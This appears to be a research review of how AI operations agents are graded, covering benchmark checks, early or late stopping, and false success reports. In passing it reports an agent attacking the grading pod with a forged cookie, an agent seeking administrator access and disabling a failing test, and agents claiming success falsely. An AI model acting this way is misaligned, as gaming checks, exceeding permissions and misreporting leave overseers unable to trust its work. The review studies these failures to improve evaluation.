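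These two runs also don't test wrong repairs. ITBench's alert check could have passed both runs, even though a restart alone also cleared the alert. To find such weaknesses, testers have to run bad repairs, such as deleting the queue or turning off traffic, and confirm that the check rejects each one.

Adversarial agents can find bad repairs that the testers did not think of. In an earlier version of Incident-Arena's tasks, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 attacked the check instead of repairing the service. It hid a program in a request with a forged cookie and sent it to the grading pod, which ran the program. Fu and colleagues blame a badly built task, in which they had left out the criteria for submitting a solution. Testers listing bad repairs would probably have missed this one, since it has nothing to do with the service.

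### Planting defects in the check

Mutation testing measures how good a test suite is by planting bugs in a program and counting how many the suite detects. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026, not the Chen who worked on Stratus) applied this method to the oracle from tau-bench. Tau-bench is a set of tasks in which an agent serves a simulated customer by changing records in a database. The oracle compares the final database with the one that a reference solution would have produced, and it looks for required text in the agent's replies.

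Chen wrote eight tests for such an oracle. Five of them concern the side effects and consistency of grading:

- Grading a run must not change the database.
- Grading the same run twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The order in which runs are graded must not matter.
- If the oracle crashes partway through, the database must return to its earlier state and the error must be reported.
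- After a run ends, the database must still hold what the agent left there.

The other three use known answers. A run that accomplishes nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and so must an accepted alternative spelling of a required reply.

Chen then planted seven classes of defect in three targets: the retail and airline versions of tau-bench and an artificial task domain. The classes had 21 variants in total, which made 63 combinations of variant and target. In six combinations, the defective oracle could not be distinguished from the original, which left 57.

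| Planted defect | Combinations | Detected | Test that was indispensable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading changes the database for good | 9 | 9 | Run that accomplishes nothing |
| The database is restored only if no error occurs | 9 | 9 | Crash during grading |
| The record of the agent's actions is not restored | 9 | 9 | None, since several tests detect it |
| The verdict depends on the order of grading | 9 | 9 | Order of grading |
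| Every run passes | 9 | 6 | Run that accomplishes nothing |
| The state of the database is ignored | 7 | 7 | Run that accomplishes nothing |
| Replies must match the expected text exactly | 5 | 5 | Alternative spelling |

The tests detected 54 of the 57 and raised no false alarm on the correct oracle. All three misses were the same variant, an oracle that suppresses its own errors. The crash test works only if the error is visible, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure.

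A workload check has the same weakness if its request generator crashes and it reports zero errors as a result. Incident-Arena's rule on missing evidence guards against this. Likewise, in a test of the check itself, a "not applicable" result should count as an open problem until somebody explains it.

Chen designed all of the defects, so 54 out of 57 is not an estimate of how many unknown bugs the tests would find. The tests do detect one real bug, in tau-bench's oracle. To work out the expected result, the oracle resets the database and runs the reference solution, but it never restores the agent's version. Its first verdict is correct, and tau-bench's own program uses only that one. Chen's program graded each run separately after it had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye passed the database comparison.

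When Chen replayed the recorded actions of 4,320 runs on a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 percent. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points depending on the agent, and the agent with the highest original score fell to third out of four. A faulty final check can therefore mislead someone who only wants to know which agent is better.

Not all of these tests suit a running service. Chen could not apply them to a second benchmark because its logs did not contain enough information to reconstruct the correct final state. A live service has many acceptable final states, and two verdicts a minute apart can differ because the service has changed. The tests with known answers are easier to apply there, and so is the principle that a check should not change the system it grades. A check that writes test posts or restarts a service can affect any check that runs after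 it.

### Damage that a healthy service can hide

A safety gate also has to check for damage that leaves the service working. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when an action succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. An agent that assumes the action failed may repeat it and charge a customer twice. The payment service is healthy afterwards, and every request succeeds.

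UndoBench therefore has two oracles. One examines the final state of the databases and other systems. The other reads a log of every call and counts how often each change took effect. If $c(k)$ is the number of times that item $k$ was changed where a single change was intended, the number of duplicates is

$$\sum_k \max(0,\ c(k)-1).$$

In trials with two small open models, agents that simply retried produced duplicates 53 percent of the time. An operations agent that repeats a command after a timeout also risks producing duplicates, and a check needs a record of the agent's actions to detect them reliably.

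To test the oracles, Sah and colleagues prepared six cases for each of 12 tasks. One was a clean success, and the other five each had a different fault: a duplicate change, a missing change, changes in the wrong order, a corrupted final state or an unhandled error. The oracles judged all 72 cases correctly. This is good evidence that they detect these kinds of error, but Sah and colleagues also wrote the oracles' rules, and only 12 cases tested whether the oracles pass good work.

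An audit still found a defect in one of the oracles. Sah and colleagues wanted to report how often agents achieved exactly the intended changes, but their first result was 0 percent for every method because the oracle had never filled in the field for the number of changes. They recalculated the figure from the logs and got 46.7 percent. A zero for every method is easy to notice, but a bug that only lowered the figure to 40 percent might have stayed in the results.

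### Good repairs that a strict check rejects

Most of these tests look for bad work that passes. A stricter check is also more likely to reject good work, and the permitted lists in Incident-Arena are a likely source of such errors. Fu and colleagues put 448 failed runs in the category of changes outside the list. They have details for 439 of them:

- 261 changed a setting in a different part of the system from the fault.
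- 70 changed a neighbouring setting in the right part.
- 57 changed the right setting but went past its limit.
- 51 changed protected settings of the database server.

An operator might accept some of these repairs, for example if a neighbouring setting had the same effect as the intended one. The agent also may not have known about the limit, since the check is hidden from it and its instructions contain only the minimum information. But not all of the 448 are candidates for false rejection, because the paper's failure categories overlap and a run in this one may also have left the service broken.

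Limits on a value are harder to judge. In 38 runs, the agent carried out the full reference repair and then raised the size of a connection pool past its ceiling. A connection pool is a set of database connections that a program keeps open for reuse. If the ceiling reflects how many connections the database can support, a larger pool may take connections from other programs at the next traffic peak, and the check should reject it. If the task's author just chose a round number, the larger pool may be harmless. Three minutes of normal traffic won't always show which is true.

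Operators may also disagree with the safety gate's result because a temporary fix is sometimes good enough for them. In 782 failed runs, the change was in place when the agent declared itself finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. The safety gate correctly classifies such a repair as temporary, but anyone who wants to know whether the agent ended the outage needs to see the outcome gate's result separately.

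Even if everyone agrees on the goal, a check that sets bounds on measurements will occasionally reject a healthy service because its measurements fall outside them. Wider bounds cause fewer false rejections but let more slow services pass.

Checks that compare text have a similar weakness. Clark and colleagues found that benchmarks which require an exact label for the root cause often marked correct diagnoses as wrong. Fu and colleagues did not grade the agent's explanation of the fault, partly because pattern matching proved too brittle. For repairs, the equivalent of Chen's test with an alternative spelling would be to run the check on a second correct repair, preferably written by somebody who has not seen the first. If the check rejects the second repair, it is testing for one particular solution.

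Having experienced people attempt the same tasks tests a check more broadly. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of the scenarios in DBA-Bench, compared with 17.9 percent for the best automated system. DBA-Bench's check therefore wrongly rejected the administrators' work in at most 6.6 percent of scenarios, and its safety conditions can't be the main reason for the low automated score.

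Operators could review Incident-Arena's verdicts in a similar way by judging a sample of the 990 runs that passed only the outcome gate. If they accepted one in five, the overall success rate would be about 45 percent instead of 38 percent.

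## How often do agents stop too early or too late, and why?

The experiment that produced those 990 repairs also shows how agents judge that they have finished. Fu and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu on Incident-Arena's 20 tasks, each in a single agent program such as Codex or Claude Code. Each model attempted every task three times at each of its reasoning-effort settings, which control how much it thinks before acting, for a total of 3,000 runs. The paper is a preprint, and its lead author works for a company.

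Each task has a reference repair, a small set of changes that corrects the planted faults. Agents made their first correct change a median of 3.3 minutes into the hour allowed, and typically made the rest almost immediately afterwards. Of the 2,967 runs with a usable record of actions, 1,638 included every change in the reference repair, but only 966 of those (59 percent) passed. Another 340 failed only the outcome gate, and 329 failed the safety gate. Runs without the full repair passed 5.5 percent of the time.

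Fu and colleagues conclude that agents are held back mainly by not knowing when to stop. Their counts don't fully support this, because about 65 percent of the failures with a usable record came from runs that never made the full repair. However, many of those agents also stopped too early, declaring a half-finished repair complete.

The next table shows why runs failed. A run can fail for several reasons, so Fu and colleagues also assigned each failure to a single class, using the first reason that applied in a fixed order. The rounded numbers are calculated from the shares they publish for each model.

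| What went wrong | Failures in which it occurred | Failures assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never declared itself finished | 317 | 317 |
| The agent changed a setting outside the permitted list | 448 | about 430 |
| A planted fault or its damage remained | 809 | 170 |
| The repair held at first but did not last | 782 | about 520 |
| The agent declared itself finished while the service was out of bounds | 756 | 466 |
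| Other | | about 50 |

The last column adds up to about 1,948 failures, 87 more than the gate verdicts give, though the count isn't higher for every model. For Muse Spark 1.3, this classification has about 311 failures and the published pass rate implies 268, but for GPT-6 Sol it has 171 and the pass rate implies 182. The counts are good enough to show which errors are common, but small differences between them mean little.

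### Stopping before the service has recovered

In 756 failures, a quarter of all runs, the agent declared itself finished while error rates, latency or other measurements were still outside their normal range. In 376 of these, every change the agent made was permitted and lasted, and the safety gate found no damage, but the service needed more time or more work.

Incomplete repairs were a common reason. Twelve of the 20 tasks have more than one planted fault, and in 595 runs on those tasks the agent made only part of the reference repair. It declared the repair complete in 549 of those runs (92 percent). Only 15 of the 595 runs passed.

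In one of the chat application's tasks, an agent can easily mistake a partial fix for a full recovery. Messages are slow to send because of a faulty connection pool, and the application also stalls every minute because of badly timed database maintenance. Fixing the pool speeds up messages, but the stalls continue. If the agent then tests for 20 seconds between two stalls, it finds nothing wrong.

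Fu and colleagues believe that agents stop when the alarm goes quiet, which fits the false reports in their test with a recurring fault.

Agents made similar mistakes in an *InfraBench* (2026) task based on a real incident at a university computing centre. Engineers had rebuilt a data server, but a central registry still held its old identity, which blocked its clients. Some agents stopped when they saw that the registry listed the server as "approved", without checking the keys behind that status. Others corrected the identity but made a neighbouring server unreachable.

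The strongest attempts at that task passed 14 of the 15 checks, restoring the data but leaving a marker that showed the incident was still open. Only one attempt closed the incident completely. Users would not notice the marker, but the operators saw removing it as part of the job.

### Waiting for a queue to empty

The 340 runs that failed only the outcome gate are harder to explain, because the agent had made every change in the reference repair. Fu and colleagues say that in some runs the repair had not yet taken effect, for example because a queue was still emptying or a program was still restarting. More often, they believe, the fault had left damage that the agent also needed to clear. Measurements taken just after the repair can look the same in both cases, even though the agent should wait in the first and clear the damage in the second.

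How long a queue takes to empty depends on the spare capacity of the programs that process it. InfoQ's *The Mathematics of Backlogs* gives the formula

$$\text{drain time} = \frac{\text{backlog}}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrival rate}}.$$

Suppose a service receives 100 jobs per second and can process 120, and a fault stops all processing for two minutes. By the time an agent repairs the fault, 12,000 jobs are waiting. The service now processes only 20 more jobs per second than arrive, so it needs ten minutes to catch up.

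If the agent declares itself finished immediately, 8,400 jobs are still waiting when the 180-second soak ends, and a new job waits 70 seconds. If the limit is 10 seconds, the queue has to shrink to 1,200 jobs before the service meets it, which takes nine minutes. An agent that stops sooner fails, even though its repair was correct and the recovery needs no further action. In Incident-Arena, agents that passed after making the full repair waited a median of only 2.5 minutes after their last correct change.

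A simple test request may not reveal the delay. Amazon's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* explains that a queue keeps accepting messages while the programs behind it are down, so the error rate that senders see shows only part of the problem. In the example above, an agent that submits a job just after the repair gets an immediate confirmation, although the job will wait 100 seconds. Amazon therefore measures the age of the messages in its queues. It also notes that a system that was down for an hour needs twice its normal capacity for another hour to catch up. An agent has one hour for a whole Incident-Arena task.

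Small changes in capacity can greatly change how long a queue takes to empty. If the service could process 110 jobs per second instead of 120, the queue would take 20 minutes to empty. At 100, it would never empty. InfoQ describes teams that discover this during an incident. Their programs can process 10,000 messages per second, but messages arrive at the same rate, so a backlog of 3.6 million does not shrink even though every component looks healthy. Running 30 programs instead of 25 would clear it in half an hour.

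Old jobs can also take longer than new ones, for example because the data they need is no longer in a cache. InfoQ allows for this by multiplying the spare capacity by a factor such as 0.7. That is too optimistic if every job slows down. In the example with 12,000 jobs, a 10 percent slowdown reduces total capacity from 120 to 108 but spare capacity from 20 to 8. The queue then takes 25 minutes to empty instead of ten, and a 17 percent slowdown would stop it from shrinking.

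A retry storm delays the recovery further. InfoQ describes a payment service that went down for eight minutes. After the outage, the senders' retries raised the arrival rate to 2.5 times normal, and the queue kept growing for another 40 minutes.

### Damage that waiting cannot clear

Fu and colleagues count 507 failures in which duplicate or inconsistent records remained. They link these to faults in the sequencer, the component that puts chat messages in order. If such a fault gives two messages the same number, correcting the sequencer prevents new duplicates, but the existing pair stays in the database until somebody renumbers one of the messages.

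Only three tasks have a planted fault in the sequencer, and together they account for 450 runs, so either some of the 507 cases come from other tasks or the count is wrong.

According to InfoQ, a queue can also contain messages that can never succeed, for instance because their contents are invalid. If the service keeps retrying them, they use up capacity without leaving the queue. Engineers usually move such messages to a separate queue after a limited number of attempts. An agent that only waits would see the backlog shrink more slowly than the formula predicts and then stop shrinking.

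Fu and colleagues attribute most of the 340 failures to lasting damage because most of those services never returned to their normal range during grading. But the soak lasts only three minutes, and a service with a ten-minute backlog would also stay out of range for that whole time. Measuring the queue's length at the start and end of the soak would have shown which services were already recovering.

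The agents had enough time to wait. One that finished its repair in five minutes could have watched the service for another half hour without losing any score. But Fu and colleagues acknowledge that agents typically had no clock and received only occasional signals about the time. The agents also couldn't see the bounds used in grading. This made it hard for them to tell whether a slow service had had ten minutes to recover or only two, or how much recovery was enough.

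### Repairs that last until the next restart

The 782 failures in which a repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger also count as premature termination. The service may well have been working when the agent stopped, but the repair was incomplete.

In one of the business application's tasks, a database has been set to read-only. An administrator can turn that mode off while the database is running, and writes succeed at once. If the stored configuration still contains the old value, the next restart makes the database read-only again. A test write succeeds whether the change is temporary or permanent, so an agent that runs one before stopping can't tell from the result which change it has made.

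Recurring triggers cause similar mistakes. In one chat task, messages fail to send during a recurring compliance window. An agent that makes an ineffective change during the window may see messages go through once it closes and conclude that the change worked.

Waiting longer would have helped these agents only if the restart or the trigger had happened while they were watching. An agent can avoid the error more directly by reading the stored setting or, if the task allows it, restarting the program.

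### Going on too long

In 325 runs, the agent reached the one-hour limit or the step limit before declaring itself finished. It had repaired the system in only 8 of these, which is less than 0.3 percent of all runs. Agents in this experiment therefore rarely repaired a service and then ran out of time without noticing. Some of the other 317 services may have worked earlier, before the agent broke them again.

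Coding agents are much more likely to keep working too long when they cannot succeed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software repair tasks and then blocked them, for instance by making the source files read-only. When only outside help could remove the block, 98.6 percent of runs gathered enough evidence to show this, but 33.5 percent still continued until they reached a limit, usually 80 steps. In one run, the agent had the evidence by its fifth step but then kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator access and disabled the failing test.

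When the researchers added a tool for handing the task to a person, the share of runs that reached a limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. These agents were blocked, so the figures can't be applied to operations agents that have already repaired a service. But they suggest that some agents keep running because they have no acceptable way to end without success.

In Incident-Arena, the more common way to go on too long was to keep changing a service after making the full repair. Agents did this after 931 of the 1,569 full repairs for which Fu and colleagues compared later behaviour. Those runs passed 53.0 percent of the time, compared with 69.6 percent for runs in which the agent made no further changes.

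One way to spoil a good repair is to raise a connection pool past its limit, as agents did in 38 runs. The following invented numbers show how it might happen:

1. A chat service needs at least 20 database connections, and the task permits up to 40. The fault has reduced the pool to 5, and unsent messages are piling up.
2. The agent raises the pool to 30, which is a complete repair.
3. A minute later, messages are still slow because the service is working through the backlog. The agent concludes that 30 connections are too few and raises the pool to 100.
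4. The backlog clears. The agent gives the credit to its second change, although the first would have been enough.

The service now works, but the run fails the safety gate because the pool is above its limit. A slow recovery can thus lead an agent to stop too early because it sees the first improvement, or too late because it sees the remaining delay and changes a setting that was already right.

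Fu and colleagues describe all 329 safety failures after a full repair as agents undoing their own success. That description clearly fits the 38 oversized pools, but it fits the largest group, the 145 unsafe maintenance windows, less clearly. The record of the reference repair tracks whether an agent carried out an action, not whether the result was correct. An agent that moved the window only once, to a bad time, may therefore count as having made the full repair even though it had no success to undo.

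The 16.6-point gap between agents that made further changes and those that didn't is probably also larger than the harm those changes caused. An agent that still sees errors after its repair has a good reason to change something else, and its run was already more likely to fail. Agents also often changed too little. In 252 failures, the agent left a connection pool below the required minimum.

### Why did faster agents pass more often?

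Agents that waited longer did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if agents often stopped before a service had recovered. The table covers runs in which the agent made the full repair.

| Behaviour after the full repair | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Declared finished within 2 minutes of the last correct change | 441 | 71.7% |
| Declared finished after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Declared finished after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |
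| Made fewer than 5 read-only checks | 518 | 63.4% |
| Made 5 to 8 read-only checks | 444 | 65.6% |
| Made 9 or more read-only checks | 607 | 52.3% |

Task difficulty can't account for the whole pattern, although hard tasks may both take longer and fail more often. Fu and colleagues tested this by comparing runs of the same task. On 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that declared within two minutes passed more often than those that waited five minutes or more, by 20 percentage points on average.

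But runs of the same task still differ. An agent that tests its repair has a reason to stop if the service looks healthy and to continue if it sees errors. Errors therefore cause some of the delay, so agents that take longer can have a lower pass rate even if waiting helps them.

For example, take 100 invented runs of one task, all with the full repair. In 60 of them the service recovers at once. Fifty of those agents stop quickly, ten wait, and all 60 pass. In the other 40 runs, lasting damage remains. Ten of those agents stop quickly and fail. The other 30 keep working, and 6 of them clear the damage and pass. The results are

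$$\text{quick: } \frac{50}{60} \approx 83\% \qquad\qquad \text{slow: } \frac{10+6}{40} = 40\%.$$

In this example, continuing never made an agent's result worse, and where damage remained it raised the chance of passing from zero to 20 percent. If all 100 agents had stopped quickly, six fewer would have passed, even though the quick agents appear to do much better.

The figures for read-only checks suggest that something like this happened. Agents that made nine or more of these checks passed less often than those that made fewer, even though a command that only reads should not break the service. The most likely reason is that agents checked more when something was wrong, which would also have made them take longer.

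Comparing runs within a task still doesn't control for differences between models. If one model tends to be both fast and good at a task, its runs will make speed look useful even if speed has no effect. The measured delay also combines waiting with making further changes, so an agent that spends ten minutes watching a queue drain falls into the same row as one that spends them editing settings.

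An experiment could separate these effects. When an agent declares itself finished, the test program would stop it and randomly choose whether to begin grading immediately or ten minutes later. Any difference in the pass rate would come from the wait. Services with a draining queue should pass more often after the wait, while those with duplicate records should fail either way.

Fu and colleagues argue that more time and more reasoning cannot rescue the failed runs, but they do not recommend rushing. They say agents should check the service under load and then leave the repair alone. The evidence supports leaving a good repair alone better than it supports the claim about time, because they attribute some of the failures to repairs that had not yet taken effect.

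### Differences between models

The next table lists each model's pass rate and the share of its failures in four of the classes above.

| Model | Runs passed | Never declared | Outside permitted list | Did not last | Stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 32% | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 13% | 20% | 24% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 5% | 25% | 24% | 34% |
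| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 27% | 10% | 26% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 6% | 12% | 30% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 16% | 29% | 22% | 25% |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | 8% | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% | 6% | 30% | 28% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | 7% | 31% | 33% | 22% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% | 36% | 19% | 25% | 14% |

The two GPT-6 models ran out of time in more than a quarter of their failures but seldom changed settings they should have left alone. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.7 did the reverse. Muse Spark 1.3 had the largest share of unfinished runs, which Fu and colleagues attribute to its provider limiting access to the model. Each result is for a model paired with a particular agent program, so the pattern might change with another program.

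Stopping too early accounts for 25 to 34 percent of failures among the five models with the highest pass rates and 14 to 25 percent among the other five. This difference is partly because Fu and colleagues assigned a failure to this class only if the earlier classes didn't apply, and a model that finds the right repair and avoids side effects has fewer other ways to fail.

An earlier study of older models, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026), classified the errors in 310 ITBench runs by three models. Gemini-3-Flash often found the right signals but stopped before checking its conclusion. Kimi-K2 sometimes quit just before solving the problem and sometimes repeated itself indefinitely.

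Repetition was not always a fault. Kimi-K2 repeated steps in more than 90 percent of its successful runs, and Gemini-3-Flash repeated itself more in its successful runs than in its failed ones. Sebin and colleagues point out that an engineer may need to read the same measurement several times to see whether a service is stabilizing. They scored the agents on how many of the true causes each one found, so the study is more about when to stop investigating than when to stop repairing.

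In Incident-Arena, each model's pass rate also varies widely between tasks. On one task with two faults in the business application, GPT-6 Astra passed all 15 of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed none. On a chat task with three faults, Astra passed none and Opus 5.5 passed 13 of 15. With only 20 tasks, this variation makes the ranking uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the overall pass rate is 43 to 74 percent for Astra and 39 to 69 percent for Opus 5.5.

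More reasoning helped little. For the eight models with five effort levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2 percent at the lowest level to 43.8 percent at the highest, while the average cost of a run rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The interval for the gain runs from -4.8 to 13.8 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no effect or a fairly useful one. Three runs per task at each level are too few to measure the effect precisely for a single model.

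The pass rate rose by 9.7 points on tasks with several faults but fell by 3.1 points on tasks with one. Extra reasoning may help an agent connect separate symptoms and look for a second fault. But an agent can't work out by reasoning whether a queue will be shorter in five minutes. It has to take another reading to find out.

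## Can the agent's own report, or a model that reads its log, replace a check of the system?

In the Incident-Arena experiment by Fu and colleagues, agents declared themselves finished in 2,675 of 3,000 runs, but only 1,131 of those (42 percent) passed both gates. An operator who closed incidents based on the agent's word would usually have been wrong by that standard. Operators may still want to avoid checking the system, because a good check takes minutes to run and longer to build. They could instead trust the agent's report, or have a second language model, called a judge, read the agent's log and decide whether the repair worked.

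### How often a claim of success is false

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies what happens when nobody checks an agent's claim that it completed a task. The paper defines false success as a mismatch between that claim and the actual state of the system. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it.

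The first of the study's two benchmarks is tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Advani took 9,876 recorded runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program had compared each run's final state with the state the task required, and 1,730 runs had failed. Advani sorted these by searching the agent's last message for phrases that claim success, such as "has been processed", or admit failure, such as "I cannot". A person read 200 of the sorted runs and agreed with the label in 91.5 percent.

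On the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps, and tests then check the state of the apps. The agent ends by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" every time they finished. Advani excluded those two designs and any runs that ended without a record. The remaining 1,879 failed runs came from four older models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

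| Benchmark | Failed runs | Agent claimed success | Agent admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | left out |

These figures are shares of failed runs, but an operator who reads "done" needs to know what share of such claims are false. On AppWorld, the two designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those records (71 percent) were false. Tau2-bench had 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones, so 7 percent of the claims were false if every successful run ended with a claim of success. Much of the difference arises because the AppWorld agents seldom succeeded, so a claim of success is less reliable when the task is hard for the agent.

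Reports of failure were much more reliable. All 454 "fail" records on AppWorld were correct. An operator can therefore act on an agent's report that it has not fixed the service, even if a report of success needs checking.

The figure for telecom may be low because agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can contradict them. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the system, but in telecom the simulated customer can also verify its state. Advani presents this explanation only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only such domain, had 15 false successes, and differs from the others in other ways. In operations, a workload check could verify the system's state in place of the customer.

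The rate also depended on the model. False successes made up 13 percent of failures on tau2-bench for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which was trained to reason at length before answering. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

### Why the judges missed these failures

Advani tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on a sample of about 300 tau2-bench runs. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a confidence level. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

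Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result, 0.64, when it read logs without the agent's final message. GPT-4o never exceeded 0.55. Telling the judges to go through the log turn by turn, or to verify a list of criteria first, made little difference.

Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident language as evidence of success. On average, three of the judges gave runs in which the agent admitted failure a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs in which it made a confident claim. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the judges also had trouble with the record of what the agent did. Removing the final message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, and it scored 0.61 when all of the agent's prose was removed, leaving the customer's requests and the agent's commands and their results.

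To use that record, a judge has to work out what the final state should be and whether the agent's commands produced it. For example, an agent that moves a booking to the wrong date leaves a log of successful commands. Advani also gave some judges the task's specification, including the expected actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 0.63.

Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it. That may be right, but the paper describes cutting each command's result to 300 characters when preparing logs and doesn't say clearly whether the judges read the full text. All five judges also predate 2026, so a current model might do better.

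The judges' results on AppWorld are weaker evidence. Their best AUROC was 0.54, but the agent had failed in all 200 sampled runs, falsely claiming success in 100 and admitting failure in the other 100. A judge that correctly and confidently answered "not completed" every time would therefore have scored 0.5.

### A detector that counts words

Simple classifiers did better than the judges. Advani trained them on labelled runs to recognize words and pairs of words that are more common in false successes than in real ones. On tasks outside the training data, their AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85. One takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

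Advani then compared how many false successes each method finds when people have time to review only a tenth of the runs. The detector caught 72 percent of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The best judge caught 13 percent, and 58 percent of its flags were correct.

The two methods had different test sets, which makes the judge's flags look more accurate than they would be in use. The number of flags, their accuracy and the share of false successes caught together imply that about 7 percent of the detector's test runs were false successes, but about 45 percent of the judge's. By the same arithmetic, the judge flagged 13 percent of false successes and 7.6 percent of real ones. If only 7 percent of runs were false successes, the share of its flags that were correct would be

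$$\frac{0.07 \times 0.13}{0.07 \times 0.13 + 0.93 \times 0.076} \approx 11\%.$$

The detector was therefore clearly better on this data, but it would probably catch less than 72 percent on new tasks. Its AUROC was 0.94 when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing. If the scores of real and false successes each follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.94 corresponds to catching about 72 percent, and 0.83 to about 45 percent.

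The detector was also much less accurate in a new domain. When it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.70. A detector of this kind recognizes the vocabulary of runs that tend to go wrong, and that vocabulary changes with the subject. It doesn't establish whether a refund exists. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83. But labelling those examples requires checking the state of the system, so an operations team would need a working check before it could train the detector.

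The detector scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but this score has the same problem as the judges'. It learned to distinguish agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, and neither group had completed the task.

### Reports from agents that had done nothing

Agents can also make false reports without doing any useful work. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding an object or turning on an appliance. A run ended when the agent submitted a report, ran out of steps or made too many invalid moves. A program then scored the state of the house and the report separately.

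For ten of the models, the study also recorded how far the agent had got when it falsely reported success. Depending on the model, 65 to 88 percent of these reports came at zero progress, meaning the agent had neither moved closer to the object nor changed anything relevant to the task. The agent may have misjudged the situation or used the report to end the run, and the data are consistent with both.

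Some models made the opposite error and didn't report goals they had achieved. InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 runs but submitted no report in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around the house. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report only 4 of its 577 achieved goals. If the test program had submitted "success" at the end of every InternVL run, the model's score would have risen from 17 to 29 percent.

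The researchers also tested whether better feedback would improve the reports. After each action, they told the agent whether something had blocked its path or the object was too far away. The share of tasks that Gemini both completed and reported correctly rose by 13 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4, that share rose by less than one point. Its false reports fell by 23 points, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting.

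This result is relevant to operations because an agent that changes a setting gets similar feedback. Kubernetes reports whether it accepted the command, not whether the service works again. Scoring the repair and the agent's report separately would also be useful in operations, since an agent that repairs a service but misjudges the result needs a different fix from one that can't repair it.

The household agents' error rates do not carry over to operations agents. The household agents saw one image at a time and had as few as five steps, whereas an operations agent can query the system as often as it likes. In Incident-Arena, agents rarely repaired a service without declaring themselves finished. They made none of the reference repair's changes in 457 runs, so at least about two-thirds of the 1,544 false declarations came from runs in which the agent had made at least one of those changes.

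### Judging a text against a known answer

Judges have done much better at grading diagnoses. In SREGym, the judge receives the agent's written diagnosis and a description of the true root cause, then answers nine yes-or-no questions. Three are about where the fault is, such as whether the diagnosis names the component where it began. Three are about what the fault is, including details such as the wrong port number. The last three are about whether the diagnosis blames uninvolved components, omits affected ones or misdescribes the symptoms. A diagnosis needs at least seven favourable answers to pass, so it can't pass if it fails all three questions in any one group.

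Clark and colleagues had an expert grade 100 diagnoses independently. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on 95 of them. To allow for agreement by luck, they report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree if each assigned verdicts at random in the same proportions as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 95 percent agreement and about 50 percent expected by chance, kappa is $0.45/0.50 = 0.90$.

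Two other judges agreed with the expert less often, GPT-5.4 on 85 of the 100 diagnoses and Kimi K2.5 on 88. They agreed with each other on 97, which Clark and colleagues take as a sign that the checklist matters more than the choice of model. If the expert was right, GPT-5.4 made 15 mistakes and Kimi K2.5 made 12. Because the two judges differed on only 3 diagnoses, GPT-5.4 must have made all 12 of Kimi K2.5's mistakes too, so using it as a second judge would not have caught any of them.

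The diagnosis judge has an easier job than a judge of repairs. It compares two short texts, one of which contains the answer, and neither changes while it reads. A judge of repairs has to infer the state of a service from a log that contains only what the agent chose to look at before it stopped. The same log can come from a service that stays repaired and one that fails a minute later. If a fraction $q$ of the runs with a given log end in a lasting repair, no judge that reads only the log can be right more often than

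$$\max(q,\ 1-q).$$

In the test by Fu and colleagues where the fault returned every second, each false report followed a successful test write. An agent would also see a successful test write after a real repair.

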